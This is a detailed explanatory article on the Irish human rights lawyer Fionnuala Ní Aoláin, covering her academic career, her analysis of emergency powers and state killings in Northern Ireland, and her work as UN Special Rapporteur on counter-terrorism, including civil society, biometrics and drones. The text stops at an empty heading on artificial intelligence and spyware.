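# Fionnuala Ní Aoláin: career, scholarship and United Nations work on counter-terrorism and human rights

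## Who is Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, and what posts has she held?

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin (born in Dublin in 1967) is an Irish human rights lawyer. She is a professor at the University of Minnesota Law School and at Queen's University Belfast, but is more widely known for her work for the United Nations. From August 2017 to November 2023 she was the UN's Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, the first woman in that post, according to the University of Minnesota's *Protecting rights, fighting terrorism*. Since 2025 she has been a member of the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria, which investigates violations committed there since March 2011. Her academic work deals mainly with what the law lets governments do in emergencies and what societies owe victims, especially women, after a conflict ends.

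Human rights law sets out what a state owes the people under its authority, in peace and in war. For instance, the state may not torture them and must give them a fair trial. International humanitarian law, or the law of war, applies only in armed conflict and governs how the parties fight, including whom they may attack and how they must treat prisoners and civilians. The two overlap when a government fights an armed group, and the University of Minnesota Law School's official biography, *Fionnuala Ní Aoláin*, places much of her writing in that overlap.

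A special rapporteur is an independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, to examine and report on one human rights subject. Rapporteurs can collect information on alleged violations and make recommendations, but they cannot order a state to do anything. The job is part-time and unpaid. Todd Nelson reports in *Breaking New Ground While Advancing Global Human Rights* that the UN covered Ní Aoláin's travel and expenses but did not pay her for her daily work, and that she kept teaching in Minnesota, often flying to New York or Geneva after her last class of the week on Tuesday afternoon.

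### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom, and for about thirty years from the late 1960s people there fought over whether it should remain so. Nationalists, most of them Catholic, wanted a united Ireland, while unionists, most of them Protestant, wanted to stay British. Paramilitary groups on both sides killed people, and so did British soldiers and the police, who worked under emergency laws that widened their powers. The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 largely ended the violence. It provided for a power-sharing government in Northern Ireland and human rights commissions on both sides of the Irish border.

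Ní Aoláin grew up in the Irish-speaking west of Ireland and spent two years at Lester Pearson College in Canada before she began law at Queen's in 1987. According to Maura Lerner's *Star Tribune* profile, reproduced in WUNRN's *UN New Special Rapporteur on Promotion & Protection of Human Rights* (2017), military helicopters flew over Belfast and barricades closed its streets while she was a student. In lectures, Protestants sat at the front and Catholics at the back, and she was one of a few who sat in the middle.

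In her first year she joined the Committee on the Administration of Justice (CAJ), a Belfast human rights organisation. According to Lerner, Ní Aoláin and a few dozen other activists worked behind the scenes on parts of the Good Friday Agreement, pressing politicians and the warring parties to include protections for minorities, women and victims. The University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *The Warrior* gives a similar account. Her own contribution to the text is hard to judge, because neither profile identifies a clause that she drafted and she held teaching posts in Jerusalem and New York when the parties signed it.

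Her part in carrying out the agreement is easier to trace. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Election of judges to the European Court of Human Rights* (2007) includes a detailed CV that the Irish government submitted for her that year. In 2001 the new Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission took her on as a consultant for a proposed bill of rights, and she drafted the section on social and economic rights. The Irish Minister for Justice also appointed her to the Irish Human Rights Commission, where she was a commissioner from 2000 to 2005. She sat on the joint committee that the agreement had created to link the two commissions.

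She has stayed involved with CAJ. Her 2007 CV lists two periods on its executive board, from 1990 to 1993 and from 2000 onwards. She was editing its newsletter, *Just News*, when CAJ (2023) invited her to give its annual lecture, and she is now its vice-chair.

### Degrees and early academic posts

Ní Aoláin earned a bachelor's degree in law (LL.B.) at Queen's University Belfast in 1991, a master's (LL.M.) at Columbia Law School in New York in 1996, and a Ph.D. at Queen's in 1997. Her CV and the Royal Irish Academy's *Fionnuala Ní Aoláin* both give these dates. Columbia had also admitted her to its doctoral programme to work on reproductive rights and church-state relations, but she completed her doctorate at Queen's. She wrote her thesis on the right to life in emergencies, with Northern Ireland as the main case, and continued with that subject in her first book, *The Politics of Force*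 (2000), a study of killings by state agents during the conflict.

The table lists her academic posts, following the University of Minnesota Law School's biography where sources give different dates. The one notable difference concerns her post at the Hebrew University. The biography lists her as an associate professor there until 1999, but in 2007 she described herself as having been an assistant professor there until 2000.

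| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–94 | Queen's University Belfast | Civil Liberties Trust researcher |
| 1993–94 | Harvard Law School | Visiting fellow and Fulbright scholar |
| 1994–96 | Columbia Law School | Associate-in-law (a junior teaching post) |
| 1996–2000 | Columbia University, School of International and Public Affairs | Visiting professor |
| 1997–99 | Hebrew University of Jerusalem | Associate professor of law |
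| 2000 to 2018 or 2019 | Ulster University | Professor of law |
| 2001–02 | Princeton University | Visiting fellow |
| 2003–04 | University of Minnesota Law School | Visiting professor |
| 2004 to present | University of Minnesota Law School | Professor, successively in two named chairs |
| 2011–12 | Hebrew University, Institute of Advanced Studies | Visiting fellow |
| 2012–13 | Harvard Law School | Visiting professor |
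| By April 2019 to present | Queen's University Belfast | Professor of law |

### Bosnia, 1996–97

Early in her career, Ní Aoláin represented the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia at domestic war crimes trials in Sarajevo, her only post close to a criminal court. The UN had set up the tribunal in The Hague to try those responsible for atrocities in the wars of the 1990s. Bosnia's own courts were also holding war crimes trials, and the prosecutor wanted someone to watch how they handled suspects. The war had only just ended, and Sarajevo still had curfews, land mines and bombed-out buildings. She told Lerner she guessed the UN team thought someone from one war zone would not fear another.

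Ní Aoláin had already written about sexual violence in war when she met women in Sarajevo whom armed men had held in what she called "rape camps". Her review essay on mass rape in the former Yugoslavia came out in the *Harvard Human Rights Journal* in 1995. Both profiles treat the Sarajevo meetings as the source of her work on the subject, and the Alumni Association quotes her as calling them a "personal trigger", but her year in Bosnia seems to have turned an existing interest into a long project. Soon afterwards, at the Hebrew University, she read hundreds of testimonies by women who had survived the Holocaust, looking for evidence of sexual violence that earlier accounts had left out.

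### Ulster and the Transitional Justice Institute

The University of Ulster, now Ulster University, gave Ní Aoláin a chair in law in 2000. In 2003 she co-founded its Transitional Justice Institute, where she was first co-director and later associate director. Transitional justice refers to the trials, truth inquiries, reparations and institutional reforms by which a society deals with past mass violence or repression. Northern Ireland, then five years into its own peace settlement, gave the founders a local case to study. CommunityNI's *Transitional Justice Institute, Ulster University* describes a law-led, multidisciplinary research institute with campuses at Jordanstown, near Belfast, and at Magee in Derry/Londonderry.

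In 2003 the UN Secretary-General appointed Ní Aoláin as a special expert on gender equality in conflict and peace-making. In 2011 the UN human rights office and UN Women, the UN agency for gender equality, jointly hired her for a study of reparations for sexual violence in conflict. In 2015 the Trust Fund for Victims at the International Criminal Court chose her to lead an expert review of reparations in the court's first case. From 2011 to 2017 she chaired the board of the women's programme at the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropic network.

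### Two nominations to the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has broken the European Convention on Human Rights. When a country's seat becomes vacant, its government nominates three candidates, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national parliamentarians, elects one of them.

Ireland nominated Ní Aoláin as one of its three candidates for judge at the European Court of Human Rights in 2004. According to the Irish Times' *European court judicial shortlist*, she was the first woman and the first academic lawyer the Irish government had nominated, as the government normally chose practising barristers. Women then held 12 of the court's 44 judgeships. The other candidates were the barrister Roger Sweetman and the sitting Irish judge, John Hedigan, who kept the seat.

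Hedigan's term then ended, and in the late summer of 2007 the government nominated Ní Aoláin again, but she was no longer a candidate by the time of the vote. The Irish Times' *Irish judge to be chosen for court of human rights* (January 2008) lists the final candidates as David Keane, Ann Power and Sweetman, but does not explain the change. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *PACE elects five judges to the European Court of Human Rights* (2008) records that Power won. Ní Aoláin has therefore never been a judge on the court, and Lerner's profile, which the Association of American Law Schools (AALS) also carries on its website, is wrong to state that she "has served on" it.

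### Minnesota, and the move from Ulster to Queen's

Ní Aoláin visited Minnesota's law school twice, first at its Human Rights Center in 2002–03 and then as a visiting professor. The school recruited her in 2004 and gave her the Dorsey & Whitney Chair in Law. By about 2016 she had moved to the Robina Chair in Law, Public Policy, and Society, the title listed in the American Law Institute's *Professor Fionnuala Ní Aoláin*. In 2017 the university made her a Regents Professor, its highest academic honour. She still holds both titles and is faculty director of the Human Rights Center.

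She kept her Ulster chair through all of this, working on both sides of the Atlantic, and later exchanged it for one at Queen's. No public announcement gives the date, but she must have moved between about the start of 2018 and April 2019. She was at Ulster when her UN term began on 1 August 2017, according to *Professor Ní Aoláin Started UN Special Rapporteur Appointment*, a notice from PSRP, a research programme on peace settlements to which she belonged. An Alumni Association profile from about the start of 2018, which refers to events of the previous December, still called her a law professor and associate director at Ulster. The biography in the University of Galway's *Gendering Counter-Terrorism Lecture at NUI Galway*, which advertised a public lecture on 11 April 2019, called her a professor of law at Queen's. She therefore changed universities during her UN term and was at Queen's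 when she left the post.

### Honours and current appointments

The Royal Irish Academy, Ireland's leading body of scholars and scientists, made her an honorary member in 2019. The Academy's profile of her gives the year as 2018, but its *27 New Members elected to the Academy* (2019) lists her among those welcomed on 24 May 2019, and her law school also gives 2019.

In 2023 she began a five-year term on the International Commission of Jurists, a non-governmental organisation unrelated to the International Court of Justice. According to Irish Legal News' *Professor Fionnuala Ní Aoláin elected to International Commission of Jurists*, the commission has existed since 1952 and consists of 60 jurists, who elect new members. Commissioners go on country missions, observe trials and advise staff on their own regions and specialities.

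King Charles III approved her appointment as an honorary King's Counsel in January 2024, and she received the title at Westminster Hall that March. King's Counsel is ordinarily a rank for senior barristers. Just Security's *Fionnuala Ní Aoláin KC (Hons)* explains that the honorary title rewards lawyers whose work outside court has done much for the law of England and Wales. Irish Legal News' *Professor Fionnuala Ní Aoláin appointed as honorary KC* reports that her nomination cited her advice to the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission and to civil society groups on social and economic rights and the rule of law after the Good Friday Agreement. The British government added that it strongly supported her UN work.

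The British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, elected her an International Fellow in 2025, according to the Academy's *Professor Fionnuala Ní Aoláin*. Irish Legal News' *Professor Fionnuala Ní Aoláin elected to British Academy fellowship* reported that she was one of 92 scholars elected that year. She was also a Fulbright Scholar for 2025–26, more than thirty years after her first Fulbright took her to Harvard. She is executive editor of Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy.

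On 31 March 2026, President Catherine Connolly appointed her to Ireland's Council of State, her newest public office, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Professor Fionnuala Ní Aoláin Appointed Council of State of Ireland*. Under the Irish constitution, the Council advises the President, who has few powers and must consult it before using most of them. The best-known of these is the power to send a bill to the Supreme Court for a ruling on whether it is constitutional. The President does not have to follow the Council's advice.

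All Souls College, Oxford, has elected her a visiting fellow for Trinity Term 2027, the university's summer term. She is also planning a book with Anne Charbord, a French lawyer with whom she has written on transitional justice and counter-terrorism. The Law Society of Ireland's *Book to be ‘insider account’ of terror response* reported on 27 October 2026 that the agency Prince Literary had signed the pair. The book will draw on Ní Aoláin's six years as Special Rapporteur, and much of it will concern the women, men and children in the detention camps of north-eastern Syria and the dispute over whether their home countries should take them back. At the time, the agency planned to offer the book to publishers before the end of the year.

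## What does she argue about emergency powers?

Emergency powers are extra legal powers that a government takes during a war, uprising, wave of terrorism or other crisis. Ní Aoláin accepts that governments sometimes need them. She mainly argues that these powers usually last longer and spread further than governments promise, and that courts and international bodies have been too willing to accept governments' claims that they need them. She began with Northern Ireland, where she had studied law under emergency rule, and later applied the argument to counter-terrorism and Covid-19.

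### Killings by state agents in Northern Ireland

Ní Aoláin's *The Politics of Force* (2000) covers killings by soldiers and police from 1969 to 1994, the year of the main paramilitary ceasefires. British forces were responsible for about 360 deaths up to 2001, roughly a tenth of the total, according to Malcolm Sutton's index of deaths in the conflict. Ní Aoláin compared cases by the dead person's affiliation, whether they were armed, which force fired and the type of operation. She argued that lethal force had become one of the ways the state managed the conflict, and did not accept that the disputed killings were spur-of-the-moment decisions by individuals.

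She divides the period into three phases. At first the army took the lead. From the mid-1970s the government put the police in charge and treated paramilitaries as ordinary criminals, a policy called normalisation. The third phase, from 1981 to 1994, followed the hunger strikes in which ten republican prisoners died. By June 1983 Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), had 13.4 per cent of the Northern Ireland vote, and Ní Aoláin thinks some officials read those votes as support for violence. In this phase the security forces returned to active operations against armed republicans.

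Specialist police units acted first, shooting dead six people in County Armagh in November and December 1982. In one incident they fired about 109 bullets into a car carrying three unarmed IRA men whom they had been watching. Prosecutors charged several officers with murder, but the courts acquitted them. After the outcry, army special forces, mainly the Special Air Service (SAS), took over, while the police supplied information from informers.

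Ní Aoláin calls the army's operations "set-pieces". Soldiers trained to kill rather than wound planned them in advance, usually on an informer's tip. Set-pieces made up 40 per cent of all lethal-force incidents between 1981 and 1994. At Loughgall in May 1987, soldiers lay in wait in and around a village police station that the IRA was about to attack with a bomb in a digger. They killed eight IRA men and Anthony Hughes, a civilian who was trying to reverse his car away from the explosion.

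Because some of the soldiers were inside the station, the attack threatened their lives and they could plead self-defence. Ní Aoláin objects that domestic law was too narrowly focused on the moment of firing and left out earlier decisions, such as whether to send the SAS and whether to arrest the men before they reached the village.

Her figures do not prove that the state had a policy of killing suspects. Of the 40 paramilitaries killed in set-pieces, 29 were armed, which fits the army's account as well as hers. She says that a written order probably never existed, and her description of Loughgall relies heavily on the journalist Mark Urban's interviews with soldiers because there had been no inquest. The evidence better supports a more limited claim, that the state had changed the kind of operation it mounted and that the new kind often ended in death.

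The legal question was whether human rights law or humanitarian law applied. Human rights law lets state agents kill only when absolutely necessary, for example to save a life. Humanitarian law, which applies only in armed conflict, lets soldiers attack enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them, but the British government denied that there was an armed conflict. Ní Aoláin argued that by the third phase the violence had features of a low-intensity armed conflict that the state would not acknowledge. Meanwhile, suspected membership of a banned organisation substantially weakened a person's right to life.

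The European Court of Human Rights later supported part of this criticism. In May 2001 it ruled that the United Kingdom had failed to properly investigate the Loughgall deaths and the death of Gervaise McKerr, one of the three men in the car in 1982. It did not decide whether the killings were unlawful.

### Three models of emergency power

Ní Aoláin wrote *Law in Times of Crisis* with Oren Gross, a colleague at the University of Minnesota Law School. The book sorts the ways a democracy can respond to a crisis into three models.

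Accommodation is the most common model of emergency powers. In the chapter *Models of accommodation*, Gross and Ní Aoláin (2006) describe it as relaxing the law under the pressure of a crisis while keeping as much of the normal system as possible. Their prototype is the Roman dictatorship, in which the republic gave one man sweeping powers for up to six months. Modern governments use emergency clauses in constitutions, special statutes or changes to ordinary law. Judges can also accommodate a crisis by interpreting existing law to give the government more leeway. The government gains flexibility while still acting within the constitution, but the altered laws and precedents may outlast the crisis.

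In *Law for all seasons* (2006), Gross and Ní Aoláin describe a "business as usual" model, in which the law does not change in an emergency and the government must manage with the powers it already has. Their example is *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that the army could not try a civilian in Indiana while the ordinary courts there were open. The Court decided the case after the Civil War ended, when it was easier to be strict. Critics call the model hypocritical because a government under serious threat will probably depart from the ordinary law anyway. Its defenders reply that a firm rule at least makes each departure harder.

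The extra-legal measures model lets an official break the law to avert a disaster, provided the official openly admits it. The public then judges the act, directly or through parliament and the courts. It may approve, for instance through a pardon or a statute protecting the official from liability, or leave the official to face prosecution and loss of office. The law does not change. In *Models of extra-legality*, Gross and Ní Aoláin (2006) distinguish this from political realism, the view that law is mostly irrelevant when a state's survival is at stake. In their model, the law still applies and the official has to answer for breaking it.

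Gross developed the models before he and Ní Aoláin worked on them together. He wrote his 1997 Harvard doctoral thesis on theoretical models of emergency powers, and Ní Aoláin cites it in *The Politics of Force*. His article *Chaos and Rules* (2003), in which he thanks her for comments, contains all three models, the idea of public approval after the fact, and an argument that emergency rules spread into normal life. The book extends his framework to international human rights law and humanitarian law, subjects she had covered in her own study of Northern Ireland. Both had also written separately about emergencies that do not end.

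### Seven-day detention and the European Court

British law on terrorism suspects in the 1980s shows how the models differ. The Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act let police arrest a suspect without a warrant and hold them for 48 hours. A minister could then extend the detention by up to five days without involving a judge.

The European Convention on Human Rights requires the authorities to bring a detained suspect "promptly" before a judge. In *Brogan* (1988), four men challenged detentions that had lasted from four days and six hours to just under seven days. The European Court ruled that even the shortest was too long.

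The British government could have brought in judges or shortened the detentions. Instead, in December 1988, it derogated. Derogation is a state's formal, temporary suspension of some of its duties under a human rights treaty during a public emergency. Ní Aoláin's 2018 *Report of the Special Rapporteur* to the Human Rights Council sets out the conditions:

- The emergency must threaten the life of the nation.
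- The state must notify the other parties to the treaty and give its reasons.
- Each measure must go no further than the situation strictly requires.
- Some rights, including freedom from torture, remain fully in force. The right to be brought promptly before a judge is not on the European Convention's list of these.

Police arrested Peter Brannigan and Patrick McBride the following month and held Brannigan for more than six days and McBride for more than four. The government defended detention without a judge's approval, saying that much of the evidence was too sensitive to show to suspects or their lawyers. If judges approved detentions on secret evidence, it said, people would stop seeing them as independent. In *Brannigan and McBride* (1993) the Court upheld the derogation by 22 votes to 4. It gave weight to the remaining safeguards, including the rights to challenge an arrest in court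 and to see a solicitor after 48 hours.

The statute and then the derogation both followed the accommodation model. Under the business-as-usual model, police would have had to rely on ordinary criminal law, which in England already allowed up to 96 hours' detention for serious offences if magistrates approved. The extra-legal model would not have included a seven-day power either. A chief constable who feared that a suspect would plant a bomb could have held him anyway, but would have had to announce that the detention was illegal. Parliament might then have passed an indemnity, or the suspect might have sued and won. This model suits a single desperate decision better than a power that police used year after year, because a government can hardly keep asking the public to forgive the same offence.

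In *Brannigan* the Court relied on the margin of appreciation, the latitude it gives states in applying the Convention. It reasoned that a national government is closer to a crisis than judges in Strasbourg and better placed to decide what the crisis requires. Gross and Ní Aoláin criticised this approach in *From Discretion to Scrutiny*, a 2001 article in *Human Rights Quarterly*, and called for closer examination of derogations. In her 2018 report, Ní Aoláin cites the article and argues that a state should get less latitude the longer an emergency has lasted.

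By that standard *Brannigan* was too lenient. The conflict was almost twenty years old when the government derogated, so the government had had plenty of time to find a role for judges. The Terrorism Act 2000 later required a judge to approve detention beyond 48 hours, and the United Kingdom withdrew the derogation in 2001. Most of the violence had ended by then, so the change does not prove that judges could have done this in 1988, but it makes the government's earlier argument less convincing.

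Ní Aoláin does not think the European Court is always weak. In 2018 she praised its 2003 judgment in *Öcalan v. Turkey*, where it held that police remain under the courts' control when they investigate terrorism.

### Two objections

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, objects to the extra-legal model. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006) he argues that officials and judges should work together to keep emergency action under the rule of law. He thinks that telling officials they may act outside it concedes too much to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who believed that law could not bind a sovereign in a true emergency. Relying on public approval is also a problem, because if parliament forgives an illegal act afterwards, the law has still been adjusted to accommodate the emergency, and no judge checked the act beforehand. A frightened majority may be especially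 forgiving when the victims belong to an unpopular minority.

Gross replies that Schmitt's sovereign answers to nobody, whereas an official in his own model must confess, give reasons and risk punishment. The official cannot know in advance whether the public will approve, and that uncertainty should discourage all but the most necessary breaches. He and Ní Aoláin also worry about laws that accommodate the government, because a court that declares an emergency measure lawful creates a precedent for the next one. Dyzenhaus shares some of this concern and considers thin legal controls that merely make an abuse look lawful worse than none.

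The weak point in Gross's reply is that it relies on officials admitting in public that they have broken the law. They have little reason to do so if they can get a favourable legal opinion in private. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, lawyers in the US government wrote secret memoranda arguing that harsh interrogation was legal.

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, start from the opposite concern, that courts will restrain governments too much. They treat liberty and security as a trade-off. When a threat grows, a rational government reduces liberty as long as the gain in security outweighs the loss of liberty. They think the executive makes this trade-off better than judges do, and that judges should uphold any measure that has a rational basis. They also reject the common view that emergency powers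 work like a ratchet, tightening with each crisis and never fully loosening. They accept that governments make mistakes, but not that those mistakes consistently lean towards too much security.

Ní Aoláin answered them alone in her review *Terror Conflated?* (2008) and then with Gross in *A Skeptical View of Deference to the Executive in Times of Crisis* (2008). Much of the argument is the same in both. She argues that a crisis gives officials a chance to obtain powers they already wanted, which helps explain how legislatures could pass the first Prevention of Terrorism Act in 1974 and the USA Patriot Act in 2001 within days or weeks. Several Patriot Act powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, but that July the House of Representatives voted to make almost all of them permanent.

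The two also dispute how Posner and Vermeule assess the harm done by emergency measures. Repressive laws can drive people towards armed groups, so a measure that looks effective in the first month may reduce security over ten years. It may also change the legal system permanently. Ní Aoláin's example in the review is Britain's Defence of the Realm Act of 1914, a wartime statute that affected executive power and cabinet government long afterwards. Posner and Vermeule draw on six emergencies in American history, and she considers that too narrow a base for claims about democracies in general.

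The disagreement is smaller than the tone of the review suggests. Ní Aoláin accepts some deference immediately after an attack, provided it shrinks over time. The joint article concedes that courts have weaknesses of their own in emergencies. Posner (2013), writing alone, later gave a more qualified account of the American response to September 11, in which Congress and the courts deferred to the executive but were not entirely passive.

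Neither side has a good measure of the total harms and benefits. The reply draws mostly on emergency powers that lasted, so it cannot show how often such powers lapse. Still, the passage of time is a problem for Posner and Vermeule's argument, because the executive's advantage in speed matters most in the first days of a crisis and is little help in deciding how judges should treat the same power ten years later.

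### How emergencies become permanent

Ní Aoláin had already described the process in *The Politics of Force*. In 1988 the government curtailed the right to silence in Northern Ireland because it found paramilitary suspects hard to convict, and it later extended the change to the rest of the United Kingdom. In 1996 an official review by Lord Lloyd and Mr Justice Kerr recommended permanent counter-terrorism legislation even if peace lasted. Ní Aoláin replied that a permanent law modelled on emergency powers creates a permanent emergency, even if it isn't called one. She also thought that officials who had used such powers for decades could no longer imagine working without them. Parliament followed the review's main recommendation in the Terrorism Act 2000.

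When she became Special Rapporteur, she put permanent emergencies first among the four priorities in her opening report to the General Assembly, *Report of Special Rapporteur on the promotion and protection of human rights* (2017). Her 2018 report to the Human Rights Council was entirely about emergencies.

That 2018 report is mostly about emergencies that governments never admit to having, which Ní Aoláin calls "de facto" emergencies. In the simplest case, a temporary law expires and parliament passes the same powers again as ordinary law. Other governments write exceptional powers into ordinary counter-terrorism law from the start, or keep them in reserve for ministers to activate. In a "covert" emergency, which is harder to spot, the government persuades parliament and the courts to read a right so narrowly that there seems to be nothing to derogate from. She calls an emergency "complex"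 when national, regional and local measures accumulate until their combined effect is hard to judge.

Formal emergencies can also last for decades. When the UN Human Rights Committee examined Syria in 2001, its emergency had run for 38 years, and Egypt's had run for 21 when the committee examined it in 2002. Ní Aoláin writes that the data "indisputably" link long emergencies with serious human rights violations. The link is well supported, but the cause of the violations is less clear, because countries in long emergencies often also have wars or insurgencies. Her account of how the right to silence changed in Britain is better evidence of how the powers themselves do damage.

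Her recommendations are fairly conventional. She recommends that governments use ordinary criminal law where it is adequate, keep to the end dates they set and have independent experts review all their counter-terrorism laws together. She praises the United Kingdom's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation as a model. As one would expect from an official whose job is to get states to obey the law, she works within accommodation, with tight limits and a strong preference for business as usual, and does not draw on the extra-legal model.

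Covid-19 tested her argument on an emergency that had nothing to do with terrorism. Ní Aoláin's article *Exceptionality* (2022) sorts governments' responses into four overlapping types:

- **Formal emergency powers.** The Australian state of Victoria declared a state of emergency under its existing public health law.
- **De facto powers.** Governments restricted rights heavily through health, policing or border rules that they presented as ordinary law.
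- **Expanded executive powers.** In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government gained the power to decide when the emergency would end.
- **Repurposed security powers.** Israel used its security service to track people's locations, until the Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that this required a new law from parliament.

She was particularly worried about the last type. Many people willingly gave governments information about their health and movements because they feared infection, and she expected some states to keep the tracking tools and the data.

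A tracker run by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) and its European partner, with support from Ní Aoláin's UN mandate, counted 112 countries that had declared emergencies under their own law. She found that only about 30 had formally derogated from a human rights treaty. She takes the gap as further evidence that states avoid international scrutiny, though some may not have needed to derogate, since human rights treaties allow some restrictions for public health without it. The legal scholar Kanstantsin Dzehtsiarou argued in 2020 that derogating would make little difference to how the European Court judged Covid measures. Ní Aoláin considers the debate over derogation a distraction from how governments were using their powers.

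Her article also describes a case in which emergency powers ended as they should. In 2006, Georgia derogated from the European Convention to restrict movement and property rights in one district during a bird flu outbreak, and it withdrew the derogation soon afterwards. She attributes such successes to narrow powers with a clear purpose.

Governments have a mixed record of giving up the emergency powers they took during Covid-19. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022. Hungary also ended its pandemic emergency that spring, but its government had already declared a new one, citing the war in Ukraine. Ní Aoláin returned to the subject in a UN paper on the use of counter-terrorism powers during the pandemic, which ICNL summarised in *COVID-19, Counterterrorism, and Emergency Law* (2023). A committee of the International Law Association has since reached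 a similar view of the general trend, reporting in *Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (Binder, Cerna and colleagues, 2025) that over the past three decades states have used emergency measures in more and more situations, with or without declaring an emergency.

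## What did she do as UN Special Rapporteur from 2017 to 2023?

Ní Aoláin was the third person, and the first woman, to hold the counter-terrorism mandate, which the UN created in 2005. Martin Scheinin, a Finnish law professor, held it until 2011, and the British barrister Ben Emmerson followed him. Ben Saul, an Australian law professor, succeeded her in November 2023. The Human Rights Council appoints rapporteurs for three years and can renew the appointment once, so two full terms would have ended in July 2023. This may be why some lists say she left earlier. Some also credit her with visits to Saudi Arabia and Sri Lanka that Emmerson made in 2017, probably because the UN published the reports on them during her term.

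A rapporteur can visit a country only if its government agrees. She can write to governments about individual cases or proposed laws, and the UN publishes the letters with any replies. Every year she reports to the Human Rights Council in Geneva and the General Assembly in New York. Much of the work is legal review. Ní Aoláin's *Human rights implications of the development, use and transfer of new technologies* (2023), her March report to the Council, lists 21 states whose counter-terrorism laws or bills she had examined since 2021, among them China, France, the United Kingdom and Venezuela.

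### The UN's own counter-terrorism rules

Her central argument in office was that the UN had helped create the abuses she was investigating. Less than three weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Security Council passed resolution 1373, which ordered every UN member to act against terrorism and its financing. States usually take on such duties by negotiating and ratifying a treaty, but this time the Council's fifteen members imposed them on every member state. The resolution did not define terrorism, so governments could use the resulting laws against anyone they chose to call a terrorist.

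In a 2021 article in the *European Journal of International Law*, Ní Aoláin examined soft law, the guidance and standards that influence states without formally binding them. Much of it comes from small or informal groups, such as the Global Counterterrorism Forum, which has about thirty members, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Their guidance enters UN training programmes and Council resolutions, and states face pressure to follow it even if they had no say in it. She argued that human rights experts and civil society groups rarely have much say either.

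The Delhi Declaration of 2022 is a mild example. The Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee adopted this non-binding text on terrorists' use of drones, online payments and other new technology. Ní Aoláin praised India, then the committee's chair, for consulting widely, but objected that the text did not deal with states' own abuse of armed drones and surveillance. She urged the committee not to base further guidance on such a narrow text.

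She objects to who writes soft law, not to soft law itself, and she relies on plenty of it, including the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Governments can fairly reply that talks on a general terrorism treaty have been stuck for decades, partly over the definition of terrorism. Police and border agencies need practical guidance in the meantime, but that doesn't justify keeping human rights specialists out of the drafting.

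### The study of civil society

In June 2023 Ní Aoláin published a global study of how counter-terrorism measures affect charities, campaigners, journalists, lawyers and religious groups. She summarised it for the General Assembly that October in *Impact of counter-terrorism measures on civil society and civic space* (2023). The study drew on 13 consultations in different regions, two surveys and 110 written submissions, 78 of them from civil society. Her team also analysed letters from UN experts and the findings of UN treaty bodies.

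She describes a "playbook of misuse" in which governments prosecute critics under vague terrorism laws, or impose so many registration and reporting rules on small organisations that they close. Banks, worried about penalties for financing terrorism, delay charities' transfers or shut their accounts, and participants in every regional consultation reported this. About 62 per cent of the UN experts' letters that the team reviewed concerned harassment through the courts. Of the submissions, 35 per cent described arbitrary detention, 27 per cent torture or ill-treatment and 16 per cent killings by the state. In some better cases, courts in Honduras, India, Kenya, Niger and Tunisia freed or acquitted human rights defenders.

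These percentages don't measure how common the abuses are worldwide, because they cover only what contributors reported and people with a grievance are more likely to contribute. Ní Aoláin acknowledges that there are no reliable figures across countries for administrative measures. Her evidence on financial rules is firmer because it comes from official evaluations. FATF tells states to apply controls only to charities at real risk of terrorist abuse. Only six of the 118 jurisdictions evaluated by November 2021 fully complied.

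### Biometrics and drones

In her March 2023 report, she described technology as following the same pattern she had found in emergency powers. A government introduces an intrusive tool against terrorists, promises to limit it, and later uses it for ordinary policing or border control.

Biometrics are measurements that identify a person, such as fingerprints, DNA, the iris, the face or a way of walking. In 2017 Security Council resolution 2396 required all states to build systems for collecting them, in response to foreign fighters travelling to and from Iraq and Syria. Ní Aoláin accepts that the threat was serious, but thinks it was far too small to justify a duty that affects travellers everywhere. Nobody has accurate global figures for how many such fighters cross borders. Governments also use the data to control migrants and watch their own citizens.

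The UN also helps states collect airline passenger data through its Countering Terrorist Travel Programme and software called goTravel. Booking records can reveal a lot about someone's life, and the system collects them from every passenger. Governments may keep them long after checking a flight against a watchlist, or share them with states that have weaker protections. She asked for an independent audit of the programme.

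Her examples show how dangerous such collections can be. After American forces left Afghanistan in 2021, the Taliban acquired biometric devices containing extensive personal data. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities reportedly collected DNA samples, iris scans and blood types from residents on a mass scale. Her case on proportionality is incomplete because she does not estimate how many attackers border biometrics have helped to catch, although governments that want to collect everyone's data should be responsible for producing that figure. She returned to the subject in a 2024 book chapter on the "datafication" of counter-terrorism, her term for its growing dependence on collecting and exchanging personal data.

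Drones moved from war to policing in much the same way. By 2023 more than 1,000 American police departments and at least 40 British forces used them. Most early police drones carried only cameras, but French manufacturers now offer a model that can drop up to 18 tear gas grenades. A South African company sells one that fires pepper spray and solid pellets. Ní Aoláin also disputes the legality of drone killings outside war zones.

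She draws on *McCann* (1995) in discussing police drones that could kill or injure. In that case, the European Court of Human Rights examined the SAS shooting of three IRA members in Gibraltar and held that judges must consider how the authorities planned and controlled an operation as well as the moment of firing. She had complained in her first book that domestic law left out this earlier planning and control. She argues that police should therefore plan each such drone flight in advance, and that if someone dies, an independent body should investigate promptly and openly.

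### Artificial intelligence and spyware

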